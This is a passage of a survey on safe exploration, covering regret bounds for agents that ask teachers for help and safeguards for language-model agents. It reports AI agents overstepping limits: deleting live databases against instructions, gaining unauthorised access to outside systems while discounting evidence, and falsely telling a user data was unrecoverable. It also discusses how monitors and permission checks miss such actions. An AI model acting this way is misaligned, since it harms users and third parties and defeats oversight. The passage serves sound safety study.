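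In this model, every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all T steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, since in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only by asking what the teacher would do. Regret is the teacher's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

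If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, in the worst case the agent's regret provably approaches 1, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the teacher would have avoided.

The proof describes each state by a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe everywhere, while the other is safe at the edges but slightly dangerous in the middle. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so the teacher's answer about one section gives no information about the others.

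Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and that μ can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. A wrong action then causes a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 40,000 on average. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

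e^(−450,000 / 40,000) = e^(−11.25)

or 1 in 77,000. No single mistake matters much here, but the agent makes far too many of them. With more questions, the proof simply uses more sections, and this works for any number of questions that grows more slowly than T.

The construction relies on a teacher whose behaviour follows no pattern, but real teachers usually follow learnable rules. A standard measure of how hard such rules are to learn is the *VC dimension* of the set of policies the teacher might be following. For two actions, it is the size of the largest set of states on which those policies can produce every combination of actions. If the teacher brakes whenever the gap to the next car falls below some distance, the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule brakes at 20 metres but not at 10. In the proof, the teacher can produce any combination across all the sections, so the VC dimension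 grows without limit as T increases.

Plaut and colleagues proved that both the regret and the rate at which the agent asks the teacher for help can approach zero if the VC dimension is finite and the states are not too concentrated in a few places. The problem is therefore solvable when the teacher is predictable. A stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, covers the case where an adversary picks the states. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with traps, and the 2025 paper answers that question.

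### Local generalization and the three reductions

Both papers rely on an assumption called *local generalization*, which is that what the teacher does in one state is nearly as good in a similar one. For any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, teacher's action in s) − μ(s, teacher's action in s′)| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

Under local generalization, if the agent in state s uses advice that the teacher gave in state s′, the extra danger is at most L times the distance between the two states. This assumption compares two actions in the same state, whereas the Lipschitz condition in methods that expand a safe region limits how fast safety changes from state to state.

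Without an assumption like this, one wrong action could be fatal no matter how familiar the state, so the agent would have to predict the teacher perfectly. Plaut and colleagues showed that this is impossible even when the teacher's policy is easy to learn.

The 2025 proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three steps, called reductions. The numbers below are for states described by a single number, with T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, and omit constant and logarithmic factors.

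1. *From constant feedback to occasional questions.* An ordinary algorithm that sees the teacher's action after every step makes few mistakes in predicting it. The new agent asks at random in about one step in 32, or 31,600 times in all. It makes about 32 times as many mistakes as the ordinary algorithm because it learns from fewer answers.
2. *From few mistakes to few catastrophes.* Before acting on a prediction, the agent finds the closest state in which the teacher gave that same action as an answer. If that state is more than ε = 0.001 away, the agent asks again. Any remaining mistake therefore adds at most L × ε = 0.001 to the probability of catastrophe, and 32 of them add at most 0.032.
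3. *From few catastrophes to high reward.* The agent itself does not change. The proof counts it as a catastrophe if a wrong action takes the agent to worse states than the teacher would have reached. At worst, this costs all the remaining reward. The expected loss is then at most about 0.032 × 1,000,000 = 32,000 points out of a million.

The check in step 2 resembles PI-SRL's distance threshold, except that it uses only states in which the teacher chose the action the agent is about to take. The threshold ε also shrinks as T grows, so an agent that will act for longer has to be more careful at each step.

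In the last step, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts. The first measures how much worse the agent's states are than the teacher's, and the second measures how much worse its actions are in the states it reaches. Most of the proof deals with the first part, because an irreversible mistake does harm by leaving the agent in worse states.

This may be the first proof that an agent can get nearly as much reward as its teacher while asking for help less and less often, in an environment with traps, infinitely many states and no resets.

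### The cost of more dimensions

If n numbers describe each state, both the regret and the number of questions are of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The average regret per step is therefore about T^(−1/(2n+2)), again leaving out constants and logarithms. This shrinks very slowly when n is large:

| Numbers per state (n) | Exponent | Average regret after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
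|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 12 | 25/26 | 59% | 10⁵² |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes about four months to complete 10⁸ steps and more than 3,000 years to complete 10¹². García and Fernández's simulated helicopter needed twelve numbers to describe each state. Because the number of questions follows the same formula, an agent that needs ten numbers to describe each state would also ask the teacher a question in about half of its first million steps.

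The cause is the number of examples needed to cover the space. Halving ε multiplies that number by about 2ⁿ, which is 2 for n = 1 and 1,024 for n = 10. To ask fewer questions, the agent has to accept a larger ε. With n = 10 and a million steps, ε is about 0.28, which is a very loose standard of similarity if each of the n numbers ranges from 0 to 1.

The table leaves out factors that make the bound worse. The full bound multiplies the regret by L(d log T + 1/σ), where d is the VC dimension and σ, which is at most 1, measures how spread out the states are. Even if L, d and σ are all 1, this factor is almost 15 after a million steps. The 3% for n = 1 then becomes nearly 50%, and for n = 10 the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

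These are worst-case upper bounds, and a real agent may do much better. Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected before the agent starts would help considerably, since the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space. They also note that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for environments in which every error is recoverable, has the same exponent. That suggests the slow rate comes mainly from the number of dimensions, and that irreversibility contributes little once the agent can ask a teacher.

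A more practical difficulty is that the agent must measure the distance between states exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has built. The distance also has to reflect the differences that matter. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray grows beyond 3 millimetres, then 3 and 3.1 millimetres have to count as far apart. For the car on the wet floor, the measured distance between wet and dry floors is zero, but the safe actions differ, so no value of L makes local generalization true.

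### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy avoids distances by assuming finitely many states and an agent with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the teacher, called the advisor, behaves. At each step the agent either acts or delegates the action to the advisor and watches what happens.

The advisor has to be *sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that reduces what is achievable in the long run, and that in every state it takes the best action with probability at least ε. An advisor that picks at random among the safe actions would qualify.

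The agent starts with equal probability on every hypothesis. It picks one at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. After each observation, it updates the probabilities and deletes any hypothesis that has become too unlikely. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the advisor.

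In the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, a sane advisor goes left under one hypothesis and right under the other. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor goes left, which rules out the hypothesis that Hell is on the left, and the agent never needs to ask about that choice again.

This check protects the agent as long as the true hypothesis stays on the list. A sane advisor never steps into a trap, so any action the advisor might take under the true hypothesis is safe.

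Kosoy measures time by the horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. The regret is on the order of the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations is on the order of the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps loses about 1,000 steps' worth of reward and delegates only ten times.

The constants are large, however. In the bound on regret, the main factor is

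(N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + number of actions))^(1/4)

With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε at 0.1, this is about 75. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, the bound on the loss is then 75 × 1,000 = 75,000 steps, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. The bound is informative only for horizons longer than about 32 million steps.

This regret is measured against the best possible policy, whereas Plaut and colleagues compare their agent only with its teacher. A sane but mediocre advisor can therefore help an agent become far better than the advisor. This works because the list of hypotheses is finite, so the agent can eliminate them one by one until it knows its environment. For a helicopter or a household robot, nobody can write down a short list of hypotheses that is sure to include the true one.

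### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers a countably infinite set of models of the world instead of a finite list. It ranks the models by their probability given what it has seen, and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

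Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and only the last predicts that a certain shortcut ends in disaster. With β at 0.8, the agent considers the first two models and takes the shortcut. With β at 0.97, it considers all four and avoids it.

An agent this cautious would explore very little, so it also has a teacher. It asks the teacher for help when it estimates that acting like the teacher might earn clearly more reward than its own pessimistic plan, or when every plan would earn zero reward in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the teacher and asks for help less and less often.

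They also proved that the agent respects precedent. Take any event E that has never happened and that a computer could recognise within certain limits of time and memory. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent will never be the one to cause E for the first time. Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model. The constant c is smaller for events that are harder to describe.

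The proof uses a second model that is identical to the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, the evidence fits both models equally well, so the agent can't rule the second one out. If β is close enough to 1, this model is always among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the teacher. The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it.

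This property is unusually useful for an agent facing unknown dangers, because most other safeguards cover only harms that somebody anticipated. But it requires extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the teacher act alone for a long time, which would raise the probability of the true model and so allow a lower β.

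The agent also treats good and bad novelties alike. *Safety cases for Pessimism* points out that a pessimistic agent cannot act on its own if every available action could plausibly end badly. More training data can help by showing that some courses of action have turned out well.

A pessimistic agent can still improve on its teacher. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the teacher chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails pays 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Both actions have precedents, so it can prefer the better one.

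### Golden handcuffs

The proofs for the pessimistic agent do not show how quickly it learns. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) designed a simpler agent and proved how quickly it learns. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible, for some large L. Once it is used to good rewards, trying anything new could, as it sees things, gain it little and lose it a great deal.

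If the agent thinks there is a probability p that its rewards will be −L from now on, the value it expects is at most

1 − (L + 1) × p

When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a teacher takes over. If L is 1,000, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger this. Teachers also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent performs about as well as the best of several teachers in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. For a million steps, that is 10,000 exceptions, or 1%, ignoring constant factors. The exponent does not depend on the number of dimensions. The agent generalises by favouring models that short programs can describe, without relying on distances between states.

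The safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognise. If the program is K bits long, the agent will never cause the event before a teacher does, provided L is at least a constant times 2^K. Each extra bit doubles the required L. For a 40-bit program, the length of five typed characters, L must be at least about a trillion times that constant.

A large L makes the agent depend more on its teachers. The theorem's limit on how often they must step in for safety is proportional to L/(1 − γ). With L at a trillion and γ at 0.99, that limit is more than 10¹⁴ steps. The limit is finite, so the rate of asking eventually goes to zero, but no human teacher could wait that long. As with Plaut and colleagues' bounds, the worst case may be far from what happens in practice.

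The agent also cannot be computed exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, since the networks seem to be similarly biased toward simple explanations, but the tradeoff between safety and performance still has to be studied in experiments. They also note that the safety guarantee prevents the agent from achieving anything that none of the teachers could, and that the agent might build a successor without its safety constraints, which a teacher who took over later could be powerless to stop.

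### When the teacher does not know either

All these positive results assume a teacher who can act well in whatever state the agent reaches. That assumption is reasonable when a surgeon supervises a surgical robot in routine operations, but much less reasonable when exploration takes the agent somewhere no person has been.

An agent can have zero average regret relative to its teacher and still make irreversible mistakes. Suppose the teacher in the Heaven or Hell problem doesn't know which way to go and tosses a coin. An agent that copies the teacher has zero regret on average but ends up in Hell half the time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial if the teacher is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually. They think that a high-stakes application needs a teacher who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

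The assumption about the teacher is fairly mild for an agent that only has to match it, because the agent mostly stays in the kinds of states the teacher would visit. Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor, but this requires the advisor to be sane in every possible state, including those it would never have reached by itself.

Even a competent teacher may take over too late. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study whether teachers can avoid every bad event, because each teacher inherits the situation that earlier actions created.

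In some ways the theorems require less of a teacher than practical methods do. The person who watched Saunders and colleagues' Atari games had to recognise every catastrophic action before it happened, while the theorems only require the teacher to know one safe action. Someone who doesn't understand a strange noise in a machine may still know that switching it off is safe. Several teachers also help, since the golden handcuffs agent learns to match whichever is best at the time. But if a state is new to all of them and has no obvious safe action, they can only guess, and the proofs don't guarantee that their guesses are safe.

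### Agents that may abstain

A teacher may not be available, and it may be impractical to have a human supervise every deployed AI system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) therefore studies an agent that has no teacher but can decline to act.

The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. In each round it sees a situation x and either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. It is positive in the most familiar situation, the origin, and changes by at most L per unit of distance from there.

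Caution is provably necessary when very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance from the origin infinite. For some reward functions, an agent that commits in the first round without looking at the situation then has infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms do this when they begin by trying every action once.

Caution doesn't always keep regret low. Suppose every situation lies at a distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds. Committing might always give a reward of 1, or it might always give 1 − LT, and the agent cannot tell which. If it commits even once in the bad case, it loses LT − 1 points. If it never commits in the good case, it misses T points. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two cases. The same difficulty arises in the Heaven or Hell problem. Here the agent can refuse to choose, but in the good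 case refusing is no better than being in Hell.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so with L at 1 a single commitment could lose almost 14 points. The agent accepts losses of that size because it can make up for them over that many rounds.

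If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the regret is sublinear. Its main term is of the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1)

Over a million rounds, the power of T alone gives an average regret of 1% when n = 1 and 32% when n = 10. The logarithmic factor is 191 even when n = 1, so the bound is uninformative until T passes about 20 million. Another term measures the reward the agent misses by abstaining outside the trusted region, and it can dominate the bound if very unfamiliar situations are common.

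Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is strictly irreparable, because a long enough run of good rounds can make up for any finite loss. The agent's past actions also don't affect which situations it faces, so it can never fall into a trap. They suggest extending the work to environments that do have traps, where abstaining would need to be safe in every state the agent can reach.

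## Language-model agents in unfamiliar software environments

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses the actions. A surrounding program, the *harness*, gives the model tools, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. This repeats until the model stops. The tools may let the agent edit files, change databases, send messages or spend money.

Such an agent starts with much broader knowledge than a helicopter controller because it was trained on a vast amount of text. It can usually predict what a command does in general, but it lacks details about the particular system, such as which of two databases holds the customers' records or whether a colleague still needs an old-looking folder. It learns these details by looking around and trying things while it does a user's task, so it explores in use as well as in training.

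Measures of danger that work for robots do not work as well for language-model agents, because similar commands can have completely different consequences. A command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from a command that deletes the live one. A cost function is also hard to write down. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a technically successful action can violate a preference the user never stated, and that a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a salary file and to send emails, but not to email the salaries.

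### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

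The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion with a rollback. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. The false claim could have been worse than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is a stronger safeguard than instructing the agent, because an agent that misjudges the situation cannot delete a live database it has no access to.

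A similar accident in April 2026 showed that backups may not help. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware later reported that the hosting company, Railway, had restored the data, apparently in full, and had extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake even if the agent doesn't.

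### Whether agents notice the danger

These are only two cases, and many agents work without accidents. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested more systematically whether agents take more care when an action is dangerous. They built 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would be contained or would irreversibly affect a shared or live system. The environment and the correct action were the same in every version of a task.

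Five combinations of model and harness attempted the tasks without asking anyone to approve individual commands. The agents acted almost as often when warned that a mistake would be widespread and irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when a mistake would be contained (65.5%).

Agents did much more damage when the target was vague. When the instructions named a unique target and the agent acted, it did exactly the right thing 67.9% of the time and touched a wrong target 9.6% of the time. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several candidates fitted, it did exactly the right thing only 8.6% of the time and touched a wrong target 75.1% of the time. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate from what they could see and acted on it.

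Agents acted on a wrong target or did more than the task required in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. Most of the models were small, and newer ones may be more careful. The warnings also consisted only of wording, whereas a real live system often contains other signs of its importance. The result is still worrying because the models knew enough to understand what "production" means.

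### Snapshots and undo

If an agent doesn't pause before a dangerous action, the next best safeguard is a way to reverse it. A *snapshot* is a copy of the files or database made before the action, which the harness or the user can restore if something goes wrong.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for restoring a system exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full. The agent or its user must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. In the PocketOS accident, the company's own backups didn't meet the first condition. A sent email fails the third, because the recipient has received it and deleting the sender's copy doesn't undo that.

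Other people's work causes a further problem. Suppose an agent damages a report at ten o'clock, a colleague adds a paragraph at eleven, and the user restores the ten o'clock snapshot at noon. The damage is gone, but so is the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to deal with this in small text files:

| Way of undoing an edit | Result when someone else has changed the file since |
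|---|---|
| Restore the whole snapshot | Erases the other person's work |
| Restore only if the file is unchanged | Leaves the agent's mistake in place |
| Merge the snapshot with the later changes | Keeps the later work if it is in a separate paragraph, and otherwise leaves the conflict unresolved |

Such a loss can be easy to miss, as a database test showed. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo procedure removed the table and the row with it. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so comparing it with that state would not have revealed the lost row.

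These were controlled tests on made-up data, so they cannot show how often undo fails in practice. They do show that someone can still have lost something after the system is back in its earlier state.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A harness can also check whether an action could be undone before the agent takes it. Waghmare and Sufi's program uses a proposed tool call and its arguments to assign the call to one of five classes, from R0 (calls that only read) to R4 (disclosures to outsiders and calls the program doesn't recognise). By default, the harness asks the user about any call in classes R2 to R4.

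Their draft ratings cover 536 tools. About 62% are in R0, and more than half of the rest are in R4. But the ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant's help, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools and were higher for 67. Some differences came from whether to count side effects, such as a notification sent when the agent changes a document.

Many tools carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive" under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. These labels are only advisory. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a census of 98,291 tools that found the labels widespread but too coarse to show what a call does.

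*POLAR* (2026) replaces the classes with a score between 0 and 1, and its harness rejects calls that score too low. Leaving out one intermediate case, the score for a single action is

- w, if another call reverses it
- w × (1 − loss), if another call only compensates for it
- 0, if it uses something up permanently or has an effect outside the system

Here w is a weight given in the description of how the two calls are related. If w is 0.9 and a refund leaves a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent could go ahead.

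Sending a routine reply and leaking a customer list would both score 0, since each has an effect outside the system. An agent that never took such actions would avoid this kind of harm but could not answer an email. Cutting off a hospital's access to its records for an hour is reversible but may be disastrous. A harness therefore has to account for both the severity of an action and whether it can be undone, and Waghmare and Sufi present their classes as a supplement to severity ratings.

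### Predicting an action's effects

An agent can also look for mistakes before it acts. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes BLACKSWAN, a method for checking actions that would change something. The model predicts the intended effect of an action and lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It checks each possibility against what it has already seen or by looking up more information, and acts only if it rules them all out.

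Suppose an agent is about to pay "Anna" but suspects that the user knows two people by that name. It can search the address book and may find that the payment would go to the wrong one. The search changes nothing, so the agent learns about its environment at little risk, like the rover that measures nearby ground before driving onto it.

On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, BLACKSWAN's success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than the strongest competing method's when the model could reason at length before answering, and 25.2 points higher when it could not. These large gains suggest that models can recognise many of their own mistakes if something prompts them to check. However, the gains are in task success and don't translate directly into a reduction in harm.

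The method can test only the risks that the model identifies. If the model does not identify the risk that a "test" database holds live data, it will not check. Looking things up can also do harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that reading a document may expose sensitive information to the model. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a SELECT command, which normally just reads from a database, can call a function that changes data.

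### Asking the user

Some facts are known only to the user, such as which of two old folders matters. The agent cannot discover them by exploring, so it has to ask. Theoretical work on asking for help assumes that an agent can tell when it needs help, but a language-model agent often cannot.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints (rules such as which data the agent may use) were either ambiguous or missing. Three attempts at every combination made 20,160 runs.

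Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs. To estimate how the agents would have performed with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. The last column shows this estimate.

| Information given | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
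|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent given no goal has a reason to ask for one because it cannot get far without it, but an agent given no constraints can finish the job without any sign that something is missing. The car on the wet floor had the same problem, since its sensors showed nothing unusual. The 4.7% figure is harsh because the agents could hardly obey rules they hadn't been given, but they rarely checked whether there were any. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs under three of the harnesses and in 26.6% under the fourth.

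Ji and colleagues similarly found that their agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, because "Which branch do you mean?" is easy to ask. Warning agents that the action was irreversible did little to prompt questions, perhaps because the warning conveys danger without identifying a missing fact. Agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, and the rate also depended on the harness. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 31.8% of runs under one harness and 10.5% under another. Ji and colleagues suspect that agents ask more when the harness gives them a dedicated tool for it. If so, adding one would be an easy improvement.

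*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in programming tasks, performance often levels off or falls as the agent asks the user more questions, while the burden on the user grows. Some of the answers are irrelevant or unusable, and they clutter the information the model works with.

### When people approve everything

Many harnesses ask the user to approve every command that could change something, rather than letting the agent decide when to ask. This produces a lot of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary tasks and counted 1,904 requests for approval, or about 1.6 per task.

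Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved.

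Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected only six of the commands that got past the check, so adding human review after it would have raised the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so owners of a real database might pay more attention. But the result fits the earlier worry about teachers who have to watch for rare emergencies. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands, which suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

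### An automated check

Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the check works. A second language model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. It also doesn't see tool output, which might contain planted instructions.

The model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

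In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 10% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed changes to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Like the agents in Ji and colleagues' study, the second model has to infer how far the user's permission extends when the user's words don't settle it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

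### Isolated test environments

Another approach is to let the agent make mistakes where they do no harm. An isolated environment, or *sandbox*, contains copies of files and services but has no connection to the real ones. Developers set a task and a starting state, let the agent work, and get a record of its actions and everything that changed. They can reset the environment and try again, which makes it useful for both training and testing.

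Ji and colleagues' tests show how much work a good test environment takes. The agents worked in containers with restricted network access. They used real programs that were light enough to run there, and imitations of larger services that accepted the same commands and returned the same kinds of error messages. A program compared the state of the environment before and after each run. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a less laborious method, ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools, so that risky actions have no real consequences.

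A sandbox, like a robot simulator, omits parts of the real environment. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that live systems contain richer information and that people working around them could clarify which target the user meant. An agent may therefore learn or display habits that suit the sandbox better than the live system.

The isolation can also fail, and an agent that has been told its actions are harmless may then keep acting as if they were.

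### Agents that discount evidence of harm

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents that happened at the company during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environments and left them connected. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

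In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models mistaking real systems for part of a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. The models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real, but tended to explain it away.

In the clearest test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model Claude Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident without the history that led up to it. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its steps. It described the output as simulated in 72% of them and did not address the question in the rest. So the model could recognise the evidence, but it mostly failed to do so during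 a task that depended on the opposite conclusion.

Another model, which Anthropic used for internal research, did investigate whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of its observations to be signs of a real system, while the original had judged 31% that way during the incident. Some of the evidence was mixed, but when Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

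Anthropic then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with changes, to see what would make the model stop. In some replays, it gave the model stronger signs, just before one harmful step, that the systems were real. The model then said they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took the step in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. Only a direct statement that the system was live on the public internet prevented the step in every replay, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

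A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. A warning at the start of a task that lasts for hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

The incident is hard to explain as a simple mistake, because better evidence changed what the model said but not what it did. Indifference to harm does not explain it well either, since the flat statement stopped the model. Anthropic diagnosed both biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning that the model kept pursuing its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence about what it believed.

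At one point in the replays, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when questioned further. Even if such estimates were accurate, they would be a poor excuse for a harmful action, because small risks add up when an agent takes them repeatedly, as they did for the delivery robot.

### Stopping once a task has gone wrong

The research model eventually came across the name of a real company, declared the company off limits and stopped. This may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that the systems were real, the model backed off every time.

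Letting the model end the task early was more practical. In the original exercise, the model's assigned target shut down partway through, so the model could not finish the task as intended and looked elsewhere. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where the target disappeared, the model then gave up within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, when the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

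Ending the task is a natural fallback policy for an agent working in software. It can leave a job half done, but it is much safer than cutting a helicopter's engine in mid-air. The replays suggest that this option helps most when the agent has it from the start, before settling on another course of action.

### How developers test for this now

Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect behaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. It has also strengthened the isolation of its training and test environments, expanded its monitoring, and set requirements for outside partners who test models without the usual safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents independently.

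Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but isolation alone is not enough, because some tests need a live internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Developers can also search old records for signs of trouble. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and missed one of the four incidents. A second, much wider search covered about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity. This suggests such incidents are rare, though a search can only find what it is designed to detect. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify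 the environment as simulated.

In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but the test does not show whether these models would also harm real systems or acted harmfully only because they recognised a test.

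## Measuring whether exploration is safe enough

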